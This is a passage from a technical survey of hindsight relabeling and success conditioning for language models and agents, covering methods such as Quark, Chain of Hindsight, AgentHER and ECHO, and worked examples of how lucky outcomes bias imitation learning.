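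Zhang and colleagues believed that HIR was the first method to apply hindsight relabeling to language models. It is now mainly of historical interest, since its models were small and its two fixed instructions conveyed very little about an answer. Later researchers extended relabeling to whole agent episodes, such as the supplier search that Ding relabeled. *RELACE* (2026) uses a relabeled prompt to estimate how much credit an agent's past action deserves, rather than having the model imitate the relabeled record. The estimate is the change in the action's probability when the observed outcome is added to the prompt.

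### Ratings as part of the prompt

A closely related group of methods keeps the question unchanged and adds a label rating the output's quality. This is return conditioning for text, with the rating in place of the return.

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) used such labels to make an existing model less toxic, less repetitive, or more positive or negative in tone. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) added them from the start of training, so that a model could learn from offensive or badly written text without imitating it later. *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) turned people's choices between two answers into labels. The main competing method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model on such choices and then optimizes the language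 model against it. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the rating with a written comment and compared the result with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to the same question relative to each other.

| | Label | Training loss | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | One of five tokens for the output's rank by reward | Next-token prediction plus a penalty for departing from the original model | Chance of at least one toxic text in 25 fell from 52% to 3.5% (PPO: 4.4%) |
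| Korbak and colleagues | A "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of code | Next-token prediction on the marked text | Average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011 |
| Liu and colleagues | "Bad" before the worse answer and "Good" before the better one | Next-token prediction on the answers but not on the labels | Human judges preferred its summaries to RLHF's by 45% to 31%, with the rest tied |
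| Luo and colleagues | A written comment on the answer | Next-token prediction on the answer | 38.7% average accuracy on five math tests (GRPO: 38.4%) |

Quark works in a loop. The model writes texts, a classifier scores them, and the program sorts all texts so far into five equal groups by score, each with its own token. Training then maximizes

log p_θ(y | x, r_k) − β · Σ_t KL(p_0 ‖ p_θ)

Here y is a text, x is its prompt, and r_k is the token for its group. The KL term measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved from those of the original model p_0. For the next round, the model generates new texts conditioned on the token for the best group.

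Lu and colleagues also tried training on the best group alone, which is a form of success conditioning. Toxicity fell further, but the texts became much less varied and less fluent. They suspected the model had overfitted to the small set of best texts. As with HIR, keeping the worse outputs in training seems to have helped for reasons the exact-fit formula doesn't account for.

Chain of Hindsight trains a model to predict the better answer with the worse one placed before it, so the model can learn from the difference between them. Because the two answers are often very similar, the model could do well just by copying, so Liu and colleagues randomly hide up to 5% of the earlier tokens during training. Human judges preferred the model's summaries 42% of the time, and preferred those of a model trained with a single label per answer 30% of the time.

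### Comments in place of ratings

Luo and colleagues argued that a number discards most of what a reviewer has to say. "Redundant but correct" and "compact but full of typos" could both become a score of 0.8. Their model learns a distribution that they write as

π(o | x, c) ∝ π_ref(o | x) · p_env(c | x, o)

where x is the question, o the answer, c the comment and π_ref the model that wrote the answers. The last factor is the probability that this answer receives this comment. The formula is the Bayes identity for relabeled goals, with the comment as the achieved goal.

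Luo and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, and sampled eight answers to each math problem. They dropped problems on which all eight answers were right or all were wrong, and kept one right and one wrong answer for each remaining problem. A second language model, GPT-5-nano, then wrote comments on these answers. Training on the answers and comments raised average accuracy only from 27.0% to 28.8%, compared with 30.4% for filtered imitation. The researchers expected this, since their method learns from every comment without filtering and so "inevitably absorbs noise".

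Most of the improvement came from a second stage. The model writes answers to a prompt that requests a positive comment, GPT-5-nano writes a new comment on each answer, and the model trains on the answer paired with its new comment. This raised accuracy to 38.7%. Before this stage, the model had clearly learned to use the comments, scoring 68.5% on one math test when the prompt contained a positive comment and 17.1% when it contained a negative one.

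The loop became unstable when the requested comments praised conciseness. Short answers earned such comments, and training on them kept making the answers shorter. The labels were accurate and did not depend on luck, because short answers really are concise, but rewarding brevity made the model worse at solving problems.

Several papers continued this line of work in 2026. *Introspective X Training* (2026) compares training on five fixed quality labels with training on written critiques. When the model is used, the prompt includes a critique, written in advance by another language model, that describes excellent work.

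Other methods add the comment earlier. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), the model writes a draft, a judge comments on it, and the model writes a second version with the comment in its prompt. Training then teaches the model to do as well without the comment. Because the judge comments before the second version exists, the comment can't reveal how that version turned out, unlike a hindsight label, which describes the same output that the model learns to produce. Luck can still introduce bias if training then favors second versions that happened to get a high score.

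The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of a separate risk with comments in the prompt: models may learn to follow even incorrect critiques.

### Which theorems carry over to text

None of these hindsight methods estimates the value of an action, so they can't overestimate it. But like other imitation methods, they still give probability to choices that succeeded by luck.

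Text generation avoids this fault because it meets Paster and colleagues' condition. The past tokens completely determine the current text, so the label adds nothing to the prediction of the next state. This is true of every label that a program can compute from the question and the output. With unlimited data, a model asked for a correct answer would always give one if the data contain a correct answer to that question.

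Luo and colleagues derive the same result from their formula. If a checker always approves right answers and never approves wrong ones, p_env is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so only right answers keep any probability. Russo adds that imperfect training does no extra damage in deterministic settings like this one. A model that imitates successful texts encounters partial texts as often as they occur among those successes, so it doesn't drift into situations its training data lacks.

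These results rest on two assumptions that often fail. The first is that the question and the output together determine the label. The second is that the model learns the right distribution for each question separately, even though users will ask questions that were not in the training data.

### Noisy raters and lucky guesses

A rater who sometimes makes mistakes breaks the first assumption. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are right, and the rater approves 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the rater approves 180 right ones and 80 wrong ones. The wrong ones are approved by luck, just as the unreliable button sometimes lit the lamp. A model that imitates the approved answers is wrong about 31% of the time, and more ratings from the same process don't change this figure.

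The model is still better than before, when 80% of its answers were wrong. In Russo's analysis, random errors of this kind slow the improvement but don't reverse it. A systematic preference, such as one for confident but wrong answers, can make the model worse.

Random rating errors are also easier to fix than luck in a physical environment, because a text doesn't change between readings. If three raters make their errors independently and the program keeps only answers that all three approve, the share of wrong answers falls from 31% to about 0.5%.

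Another remedy is to train a model to predict the comment from the question and the answer. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) adds this prediction task to ordinary reinforcement learning, mainly because comments show where an answer went wrong. A model that learned the task well would also predict only a 10% chance that the rater approves a certain kind of wrong answer. This prediction averages over outcomes, which imitation does not do, but the model would still have to use it when choosing what to write.

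The second assumption fails even with a perfect checker. Consider a model that answers multiple-choice questions with three options. Half the time it reasons, and is right in 90% of cases. The other half it guesses, and is right in a third of cases. Out of 600 answers, the checker marks these as correct:

| | Correct | Wrong | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Guessing | 100 | 200 | 300 |

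Guesses make up 100 of the 370 answers labeled "correct", or 27%. A model that learns to imitate these answers will guess on 27% of new questions. Its accuracy rises from 62% to 75%, but a model that always reasoned would reach 90%.

A right guess is a matter of luck here because the model can't detect any difference between the questions where guessing B works and those where it doesn't. Given what the model can tell apart, a guess has a one in three chance of being right. The model does choose the guess itself, and the checker's verdict on a given answer never changes, so a model that memorized the answer to one question would have learned something true. On a new question, however, the memorized letter is useless and only the habit of guessing carries over. Paster and colleagues' condition therefore holds for each question taken separately, but fails for a group of questions that look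 alike to the model and have different answers.

Repeated training can reduce the share of guesses. If the model always samples under the label "correct" and trains only on its newest answers, the odds that it reasons rather than guesses grow by a factor of 2.7 each round. It then reasons in 73% of cases after one round, 88% after two and 95% after three. HIR, Quark and the second stage of Luo and colleagues' method all sample only under the best label, but they keep older data for different lengths of time.

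Sampling under all labels would undo some of this progress. Suppose that, after the first round, the model answers half the questions under the label "correct" and half under "wrong". When asked for wrong answers, it guesses 87% of the time, because most wrong answers in the data were guesses. The pooled answers then contain more guessing than reasoning. After the next round, a model asked for correct answers reasons only 67% of the time, down from 73%. Eysenbach and colleagues and Štrupl and colleagues both described this averaging over goals for agents.

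Lu and colleagues found that Quark did much worse when they sampled under random labels. The worst of 25 texts had an average toxicity of 0.286, compared with 0.194 when they sampled only under the best label. They attribute this to random labels producing fewer good texts to learn from. That is probably enough to explain the difference, since the classifier gives a fixed text a stable score, which leaves little luck to average over.

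Asking more raters doesn't expose a lucky guess if they look only at the final answer, because they will all agree it is right. Open-ended questions help more because guesses rarely succeed. If a guess succeeds once in a hundred tries, guesses make up only about 1% of the correct answers in the example. Raters can also read the reasoning. One sample comment in Luo and colleagues' paper begins "Correct final result but unclear and incomplete reasoning". Unlike a plain "correct", a label like this distinguishes a guess from a derivation.

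### What the experiments say about noisy labels

HIR's results provide no evidence about bias from luck. Its script checked answers against a key, so there were no rater errors. Ten of the twelve tasks were multiple choice, so the model could have guessed some answers correctly. An output of only "(C)" does not show whether the model guessed or worked out the answer, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure lucky guesses.

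The toxicity results have a different limitation. Korbak and colleagues scored their models' texts with the same classifier that had set the training labels, so any toxic text that the classifier missed in training would also have counted as a success in the test. Lu and colleagues also used one toxicity service for both purposes, but they added human judges. On prompts like those in training, the judges found Quark's text less toxic than PPO's in 12% of comparisons and more toxic in another 12%. On story prompts, they favored Quark by 15% to 8%. Judges who compare single texts may miss differences in rare toxic outputs, but their judgments on the training-like prompts don't support Quark's small lead over PPO in the automatic scores.

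Chain of Hindsight learned from human choices, which are bound to contain errors, and human judges still preferred its outputs to those of RLHF. But both methods learned from the same choices, so the comparison can't show how much those errors harmed either one.

Luo and colleagues compared better and worse feedback by having GPT-5-nano write each comment in two styles, one like a professional reviewer's and one like a casual user's. A casual comment might say that the writer isn't sure about the logic but that the answer matches what they expected. Average accuracy rose from 27.0% before training to 32.8% with casual comments and 35.3% with professional ones, so the method works fairly well even with vague comments. But GPT-5-nano wrote both comments in a single response and may have reached the same verdict in both. If so, the experiment varied the wording but not the error rate. Measuring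 the effect of luck in the label would require reversing a known share of the verdicts at random and training on the result.

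## Agents whose failed attempts receive a new instruction, 2019 to 2026

An agent that visits websites, calls tools or moves objects doesn't fully control its next state, unlike a model that only writes text. A new instruction can describe almost anything the agent achieved in a failed attempt, but that result may have depended on luck.

### Learning to write the instruction

In hindsight experience replay, the new goal was a state that the agent had reached, so a program could copy it from the record. A written instruction is harder to produce, so Cideron, Seurin and colleagues (2019), in *HIGhER*, trained a second neural network to write it, using the agent's own successes as examples. Whenever the agent fulfilled an instruction such as "Fetch a tiny light blue ball", the program stored the instruction with the final state. The second network learned to predict the instruction from the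 state, and then wrote new instructions for failed attempts. A value learner trained on the original and relabeled attempts.

The agent moved through a 10 by 10 grid containing ten objects. Without relabeling, it picked up the right object only about 10% of the time after five million steps. With relabeling, it did nearly as well as an agent whose new instructions came from a program that made no mistakes. Relabeling began after 1,000 successes, when fewer than a fifth of the instructions written by the network were correct. The network's accuracy eventually reached 78%.

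Cideron and colleagues also tested how much wrong labels matter. They replaced each of the four attributes in the flawless program's instructions (shade, size, color and type) with a wrong one half of the time. About one instruction in 16 was then entirely right, but the agent performed 80% as well as it did with perfect labels.

This is reassuring about wrong labels but is little evidence about luck. The replacements happened regardless of what the agent had done, so they favored no action over another. When luck decides an outcome, the label is correct, but the data lack the records in which the same action failed.

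### Six systems that use language models

Since 2025, language models have written the new instructions. Four of the systems described here use these instructions to train the agent, and two use them to improve notes that the agent consults.

AgentHER, the system that Ding illustrated with the supplier search, collects failed attempts from GPT-3.5-turbo, a model chosen because it is weak. It discards attempts with serious reasoning errors and lists what each remaining attempt achieved. One language model, gpt-4o-mini, writes an instruction to match, and a second, Qwen2.5-72B, checks the instruction against the record of the attempt. Both models must be sufficiently confident. After three unsuccessful tries, however, a fallback accepts some instructions that the second model never approved. AgentHER then uses the relabeled attempts to fine-tune an existing model (train it further) and to teach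 it that the record fits the new instruction better than the old one.

*Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Hindsight Supervised Learning. A separate language model reviews each completed attempt and lists all the goals the agent achieved. The agent trains on the attempt paired with these goals, in addition to its usual training. Two other techniques, irrelevant-action masking and sample reweighting, change how much particular actions and examples count.

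*Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) describes ECHO, which adds plans to an agent's memory without changing its weights. A language model proposes goals that the agent could have reached and writes a plan for each, or declines if it finds none. In one attempt, the agent failed to pick up a grey key but saw a grey star on the way, so ECHO stored a plan for picking up the star. ECHO goes further than relabeling because the plan can differ from what the agent did. If two plans serve the same goal, ECHO keeps the shorter one.

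BREW also builds up written knowledge. In *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues, 2025), a language model summarizes a failed attempt and writes a task that the agent's behavior would have solved. The agent then performs this task, and a grader marks the result. A model called the Reflector draws lessons from the new attempt and its grade, and another model merges these lessons into a collection of short guides.

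*Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses Craftax, a survival game. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, reads a text version of an attempt and suggests instructions the agent might have been following. The program computes a similarity score between each step and each instruction, and counts the instruction as fulfilled if the score exceeds 0.9. A value learner then trains on the relabeled attempts.

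The sixth system, from *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), further trains robot models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The robot makes a group of attempts at one instruction. If their average reward is below 0.8, a model that can interpret video describes what the robot did in one of the failed attempts, or outputs "Nothing". The video model then scores every attempt in the group under the new instruction. The system trains the robot model with GRPO on both instructions.

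| System | Test | Comparison | With relabeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHER, by Ding | WebArena: 200 unseen tasks on websites | 17.8% when trained on successes only | 26.5% |
| Hindsight Supervised Learning, by Li and colleagues | ALFWorld: household tasks in text | Methods using all the demonstrations | Better, with a quarter of the demonstrations |
| ECHO, by Hu and colleagues | XMiniGrid: finding objects in four rooms | A basic agent without memory | 80% higher average reward |
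| BREW, by Kirtania and colleagues | OSWorld: tasks in desktop programs | 56.8% for BREW without relabeling | 61.7% |
| Open-ended relabeling, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Craftax: 22 instructions | 18.2% when trained on the game's true rewards | 33.1% |
| Learning from Hindsight, by Xu and colleagues | A new task on a physical robot arm | 22% with GRPO alone | 56% |

Some of these gains need qualifying. When Ding paired failed attempts with random instructions, the agent still reached 20.4% on WebArena, so part of AgentHER's improvement may not depend on accurate labels. Relabeling raised BREW's scores by 1.7 to 4.9 points, depending on the test, and on OSWorld it used only about ten relabeled attempts. ECHO was less successful when the agent had to gather information from simulated colleagues. It needed about 1.6 fewer messages per question than the basic agent, but Reflexion, another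 memory method, answered more accurately.

### A discount found by luck

The world outside the model is unpredictable. A shop can change its prices between two visits, a customer may not answer a question, and an object can slip out of a gripper. Tool errors account for 25.4% of the failures Ding collected in ToolBench, a test in which agents call online services, compared with 4.2% in WebArena. He attributes the difference to unreliable remote services.

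Paster and colleagues required that a reliable label add nothing to the prediction of the next state. A label such as "buy at a discount" violates this condition if the attempt involved a coupon code, because the label reveals that the code worked.

Suppose a shopping agent has failed 1,000 attempts at goals other than getting a discount. In 900 of them it took route X, a search for coupon codes, which produces a discount 20% of the time. In the other 100 it took route Y, the shop's clearance page, which produces one 90% of the time. The agent can't tell in advance whether a route will work that day.

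| | Discount | No discount | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route X | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Route Y | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The 270 attempts that found a discount receive the new instruction "buy at a discount". Every one of these labels is accurate, but two thirds of the attempts used X. A model that imitates them finds a discount with probability

2/3 · 0.2 + 1/3 · 0.9 = 0.43

This is better than the 27% before training, but an agent that always took route Y would reach 90%.

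### Accurate labels and repeatable outcomes

AgentHER's second model checks whether a record satisfies its new instruction. It reads only that one record and instruction, and the agent doesn't run the task again, so the check can't show whether the same actions would satisfy the instruction a second time.

Human reviewers made the same kind of check on a sample of the accepted labels and found 97.1% valid for WebArena and 96.0% for ToolBench, compared with 94.1% and 92.3% when a single model was the judge. In the discount example, every label would be valid, but the imitator would still prefer the worse route.

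Ding supports AgentHER with a proposition about a perfect judge, which approves a record exactly when the record is a valid demonstration of the new instruction. According to the proposition, an ideal agent could have produced every accepted pair. In the discount example, the ideal agent always takes route Y, so it could never have produced the 180 records with route X. Yet these records meet Ding's definition of validity, which requires that the observations support the instruction and that both judges be confident of success. The proposition therefore fails when luck makes a poor action succeed. Even when an ideal agent could have produced every record, the proportions may be wrong, and an imitator learns those proportions.

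Ding himself calls the result a plausibility argument, not a guarantee. It comes with a bound for imperfect judges, in which the expected gain over training on successes alone is at least

p · Δ − (1 − p) · ε

Here p is the share of valid labels, Δ is the gain with perfect labels, and ε limits the harm from one bad pair. Luck lowers Δ rather than p. Because the bound takes Δ as given, a better judge can't make up for the loss.

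A filter can make lucky outcomes a larger share of the data. The simplest version of AgentHER's first stage uses keyword matching and treats an attempt as unrecoverable if it classifies the failure as a tool error. This is sensible for a single attempt, since a crashed tool leaves little to learn from. But if a tool works only half the time, removing the attempts in which it crashed makes it look dependable in the remaining records.

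### Running the task again

One can test whether an outcome is repeatable by repeating the actions. Suppose a program repeats the recorded route of all 270 discount attempts and keeps only those that succeed again. On average, 36 attempts with X and 81 with Y remain. A model that imitates these takes X 31% of the time and finds a discount in 68% of cases. If the program repeats the remaining attempts and again keeps only the successes, a model that imitates those finds a discount in 84% of cases.

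In BREW, Kirtania and colleagues rerun each relabeled task, but their algorithm has no step that rejects lucky attempts. It sends every new attempt and its grade to the Reflector, whether the attempt passed or failed.

Rejecting the failures would not have helped much, because the agent receives the new task and decides again what to do instead of repeating its recorded actions. If the shopping agent still takes route X nine times out of ten, 270 reruns produce about 49 successes with X and 24 with Y, the same two-to-one ratio as before.

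Keeping the failures, as BREW does, is more useful. About 194 of the reruns with X would fail and only 3 of those with Y, so counting the failures would show which route is better. However, the Reflector examines each attempt separately, so the model that merges the Reflector's lessons would have to infer the pattern from their wording.

A later stage of BREW offers better protection. It generates several versions of each guide and scores them partly by the agent's average success on tasks held back for this purpose. A guide that recommended coupon codes would tend to lower this average. But Kirtania and colleagues built the guides from only 20 or 30 training tasks per test, few enough that a lucky run could determine which version scores highest.

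About half of BREW's reruns fail, even though a language model wrote each task to fit what the agent had just done. Bad luck may explain some of these failures, but the model may also have misdescribed the attempt, or the agent may have chosen different actions the second time. The experiments don't separate these causes.

Hu and colleagues did separate the causes of failure in a similar check of ECHO. They gave the agent 40 of its stored plans, and it reached the goal with 34 of them. In four of the six failures the agent departed from the plan, and in the other two the plan contained an impossible step. But the program puts every object back where it started after each attempt, so an object the agent found by accident will be in the same place next time, and what the agent learned from finding it remains true. The check therefore shows that the plans are mostly sound when the surroundings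 stay the same.

ECHO's rule of keeping the shortest plan could do harm in less stable environments. If route X takes fewer steps than route Y, one success with a coupon code is enough for ECHO to store X as the plan for getting a discount. Later failures don't remove it, since only a shorter plan can replace it. An agent that followed this plan would succeed 20% of the time, less often than before it had a memory. Hu and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, that a very short plan stored early could block better ones. They found this to be very rare, because the language model doesn't have to propose a goal.

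### Masks and weights

The two techniques in Hindsight Supervised Learning address what Li and colleagues call suboptimality in the relabeled data. An agent that happens to achieve one goal while pursuing another has usually taken actions that the achieved goal didn't require. Irrelevant-action masking is meant to keep the model from learning these actions. If the shopping agent read product reviews before looking for a coupon, masking can remove the steps spent on reviews but not the coupon search, which did lead to the discount.

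Reweighting could in principle do more. Suppose each relabeled attempt is weighted in inverse proportion to how often the agent tried its route, which is the idea behind Eysenbach and colleagues' normalization. The imitator then chooses between X and Y at odds of 0.2 to 0.9 and finds a discount 77% of the time. These weights require a count of all attempts, including those without a discount. ESPER's averaging over similar attempts needs the same information. A weight based only on the quality of a single successful record can't correct for luck, because a lucky attempt may be short and free of wasted steps.

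### Averages over chance

Zhang, Wang and colleagues came close to building chance into the choice of instruction. They imagine an ideal agent that earns as much as possible on average over the environment's random transitions. Let V_i(s) be the reward this agent can expect from state s under instruction i. A new instruction i′ is suitable at step t if

V_i′(s_{t+1}) > V_i(s_{t+1})

where i is the original instruction. The values average over everything that might happen after s_{t+1}, so a long shot that later paid off gets no undue credit.

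However, luck may have determined s_{t+1}, the state that the action led to. If a coupon code has just worked, the value of "buy at a discount" is high in the new state, even if such codes rarely work. The comparison is also between two instructions, but the learner needs to compare actions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues could not compute these values, so they relied on the language model's suggestions and the similarity threshold.

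Their learner may overestimate values for the same reason as hindsight experience replay. In the pseudocode, it trains only on relabeled attempts, whereas hindsight experience replay also keeps a copy of each attempt under the commanded goal. An unlucky attempt would appear under the instruction it failed to fulfill only if the language model suggested that instruction anyway. Failed tries within an otherwise successful attempt remain in the data, which should limit the error when the agent can try again.

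### Scoring the whole group

One of the two challenges Xu and colleagues name is that a model asked to describe a video usually produces some instruction, even if the robot only moved by accident or the description doesn't fit the scene. They therefore give the model a list of the objects present and count behavior as meaningful only if the gripper touched something. A separate query then scores success, with half a point if the video is unclear. Neither challenge concerns luck in the environment, and a lucky grasp passes these checks because they test whether the label is accurate.

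The other challenge is that the robot chose its actions under the old instruction but learns from them under the new one. The exact correction takes the ratio of each action's probability under the new instruction to its probability under the old one, and multiplies these ratios over all steps so far. Over long attempts, the product has a median of about two trillionths, which makes it useless. Xu and colleagues use only the current step's ratio, which has a median of 0.94, and accept a small bias. This mismatch is unrelated to luck, like the one Lanka and Wu described in hindsight experience replay, and the environment's probabilities would cancel out of the ratio.

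Yet their system partly corrects for luck, through a step they introduced for another reason. GRPO compares the attempts in a group with each other, so they all need the same instruction. After the system takes a new instruction from one attempt, the model scores the others under it too, which brings back the failures that relabeling normally leaves out.

Suppose the shopping agent makes its attempts in groups of eight, the size Xu and colleagues used in simulation. The instruction "buy at a discount" arises only when the attempt picked for relabeling found a discount, so that attempt always counts as a success. The other seven are an ordinary sample. Over many groups, route X appears to work 28% of the time and route Y 93%, close to the true rates of 20% and 90%. The average success rate in a group is 36%. Attempts with X tend to score below that average and attempts with Y above it, so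 training shifts the agent toward Y. With only one attempt per group, both routes would appear to work every time.

Xu and colleagues report a result that fits this account. They adapted Hindsight Instruction Relabeling, which imitates relabeled outputs, to one of their simulated robot tests. After 20 training steps, it succeeded 1.5% of the time, compared with 22.8% for GRPO alone and 29.1% for Learning from Hindsight. But the methods differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to how they handle luck.

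### What the experiments varied

Several experiments with these systems varied the amount of noise, but not in the environment's response to an action. Cideron and colleagues corrupted the instructions. Ding removed AgentHER's confidence filter, which raised the share of invalid labels from 2.9% to 15.0% and lowered success on WebArena from 26.5% to 22.3%. Xu and colleagues varied the randomness of the robot's choices and found that a moderate amount worked best, because varied failures gave the relabeling model more to describe. They also moved the objects to new starting positions, which changes the task but not how predictably an object behaves once the robot touches it.

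None of the experiments described here varies only the environment's randomness, so the size of the bias from luck in these systems is unmeasured. AgentHER's gains were at least as large on ToolBench, which has unreliable services, as on WebArena (7.6 to 11.4 points against 7.6 to 8.7). But the two tests also differ in their tasks, their amounts of data and the kinds of failure they produce, so these results don't establish that luck does little damage.

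The improvements over earlier training don't rule out bias either. Relabeling also improves the shopping agent, from 27% to 43%, and a researcher who saw only these two figures would have no reason to suspect that 90% was possible.

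## What imitating successful attempts optimizes, 2026

The shopping agent's gain from 27% to 43% follows exactly from a formula that Russo presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. The formula applies to success conditioning, which means imitating attempts that met one fixed criterion. The relabeled discount attempts qualify because they include every attempt that found a discount and no others.

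### How much one round improves the policy

Let π₀ be the behavior policy. Q(s, a) is the chance of success after action a in state s when π₀ chooses the later actions, and V(s) is the chance of success from s. By the Bayes identity for relabeled goals, with success as the goal, a model that imitates the successes learns

π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) · Q(s, a) / V(s)

Russo measures how much the choice of action matters with a quantity called action-influence:

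I(s) = (standard deviation of Q(s, a) / average of Q(s, a))²

Both are taken over actions drawn from π₀. Russo's Proposition 4.4 states that three quantities are equal in every state:

- the relative gain in the chance of success from choosing one action with π₊ and all later ones with π₀
- the chi-squared divergence χ²(π₊ ‖ π₀), which is the average of (π₊/π₀ − 1)² over actions drawn from π₀
- the action-influence I(s)

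The proof starts from the formula for π₊, which makes the relative change π₊/π₀ − 1 equal to (Q − V)/V. Squaring this and averaging over π₀ gives the action-influence, so the second and third quantities agree. The gain is the average of Q − V under π₊. Since Q − V averages to zero under π₀, the gain comes only from the change in policy and equals the average of (Q − V)²/V under π₀. Dividing by V gives the action-influence again.

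For the lamp with two equally common buttons, Q averages 3/4 with a standard deviation of 1/4, so the action-influence is 1/9 and the success rate rises by a ninth, from 3/4 to 5/6. The shopping agent's action-influence is 0.605, so its success rate is multiplied by 1.605, rising from 27% to 43%.

In Russo's example with success rates of 0.495 and 0.505, the action-influence is only 0.0001, and one round of success conditioning closes 1% of the gap between the behavior policy and the best one. In his account, success conditioning fails by hardly changing the policy.

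Only some kinds of luck reduce the action-influence. Suppose the lamp turns on by itself half the time, whichever button the agent presses. The buttons' success rates become 1 and 3/4, and the action-influence falls from 1/9 to 1/49. If instead a loose wire keeps the lamp dark half the time, the rates become 1/2 and 1/4. The standard deviation and the average both halve, so the action-influence is still 1/9. Successes that happen regardless of the action make good and bad actions harder to tell apart, while random failures only mean the agent needs more attempts to collect the same number of successes.

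### The optimization problem behind it

Russo's main theorem, Proposition 4.1, identifies a problem to which π₊ is the exact solution. Let d(s) be the average number of visits to s per attempt, and d₊(s) the same number among successful attempts only. The problem is to maximize

L(π) = Σ_s d(s) · Σ_a π(a | s) · (Q(s, a) − V(s))

subject to

Σ_s d₊(s) · χ²(π ‖ π₀) ≤ Σ_s d₊(s) · I(s)

with the divergence computed separately in each state. L estimates how much a new policy π improves the success rate, on the assumption that it visits the same states as the old one. The constraint keeps π close enough to π₀ for the estimate to be useful. PPO belongs to the same family of methods, but there an engineer chooses how far the policy may move. In success conditioning, the action-influence in the data determines the limit. The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which L is largest within the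 limit when the relative changes in the policy are proportional to (Q − V)/V. As shown above, those of π₊ are equal to it.

The chi-squared divergence divides by π₀(a | s), so it heavily penalizes making a rare action common but only lightly penalizes dropping an action. Under a fixed limit on this divergence, the highest probability a policy can give to an action with original probability δ shrinks in proportion to √δ, but only in proportion to 1/log(1/δ) under a comparable limit on KL divergence. In the lamp example, one round closes a third of the gap to the best policy when the agent presses both buttons equally often, but only 9% when it presses the reliable button a tenth of the time.

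The identity covers a change to a single action, and Corollary 4.5 extends it to whole attempts. In every state, choosing one action with π₊ and the rest with π₀ is at least as good as using π₀ throughout. The same is true in whatever state comes next, so using π₊ for the second action can't lower the success rate either, and so on to the end of the attempt. Exact success conditioning therefore never lowers the success rate, even in a stochastic environment. From each state s, the rate rises by at least the fraction I(s).

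### From the exact policy to a trained model

Russo trained no models, and nearly all his results concern π₊ itself, which a real model only approximates. The exception is Proposition 6.1. Let Δ be the amount by which a model's prediction loss on successful attempts exceeds that of π₊. The model's success rate then differs from that of π₊ by at most

√(M · Δ / 2)

M compares how often π₊ visits a state with how often that state occurs in successful attempts, and takes the largest such ratio. (The main text of the paper prints the ratio upside down, but the proof uses this version.)

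Luck affects M because successful attempts include lucky draws that the imitator can't repeat. Suppose a coin toss puts a robot in an easy room, where it succeeds 90% of the time, or a hard room, where it succeeds 10% of the time. Only 10% of the successful attempts then come from the hard room. The trained robot will still start there half the time, five times as often as in its training data, so M is 5. If Δ is 0.01, the possible error grows from 7 percentage points to 16.

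According to Russo, M is 1 whenever transitions are deterministic, as in text generation. This is right for attempts that start from the same state, but not for a mixture of questions. If half the questions are easy and half are hard, and their success rates match those of the two rooms, nine tenths of the correct answers come from easy questions and M is again 5. Keeping the same number of correct answers for each question would avoid this, if the model sometimes gets each one right.

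*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method with a similar effect. For each question, it averages the training signal over only the correct samples, so a question the model rarely solves counts as much as an easy one. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, divides by the total number of samples instead. The paper notes that the two methods optimize different objectives. Russo proved that REINFORCE is a form of success conditioning in which the agent collects new attempts after every small update.

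The identity also suggests a way to check progress without running the new model. An engineer can compute the chi-squared divergence between the old and new models on successful attempts that were not used for training. A value near zero means the round achieved little. A large value is harder to interpret, since a badly trained model can also differ greatly from the old one. Russo leaves open how well the check works in practice.

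### One fixed goal or many relabeled ones

Relabeling made agents worse in several of the earlier examples. This is consistent with Russo's guarantee, which compares the imitator with the policy that produced the data. If the data combine attempts made for different goals, that policy is an average over those goals, and the agent may already do better than this average when asked for one of them.

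The shopping agent's 27%, for instance, is how often it found a discount while trying to do something else. If it already chose the coupon search and the clearance page equally often when asked for a discount, it would find one 55% of the time, and imitating the relabeled attempts would reduce this to 43%.

The two-state environment of Štrupl and colleagues allows a direct comparison of two learners. Neither they nor Russo made this comparison, but it follows from their formulas. Each action is named after a state and leads to it with probability 0.6. One learner keeps the commanded goals and imitates only the attempts that reached them. The other relabels every attempt with the state it reached. Both start with random actions and train only on their newest attempts.

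| Round | Right action, successes only | Success rate | Right action, relabeled | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.520 | 0.60 | 0.520 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.538 | 0.60 | 0.520 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.554 | 0.60 | 0.520 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.597 | 0.60 | 0.520 |

The first learner multiplies the odds of the right action by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, in every round. The second stops improving after one round. In the data for round 2, 60 out of 100 attempts at goal 0 use action 0, and 36 of those succeed. The other 40 use action 1, and 16 of those succeed. Imitating only the successes gives action 0 a probability of 69%. Relabeling adds 48 attempts that aimed for goal 1 but ended in state 0, 24 with each action. The totals are then 60 and 40, so the probability goes back to 60%.

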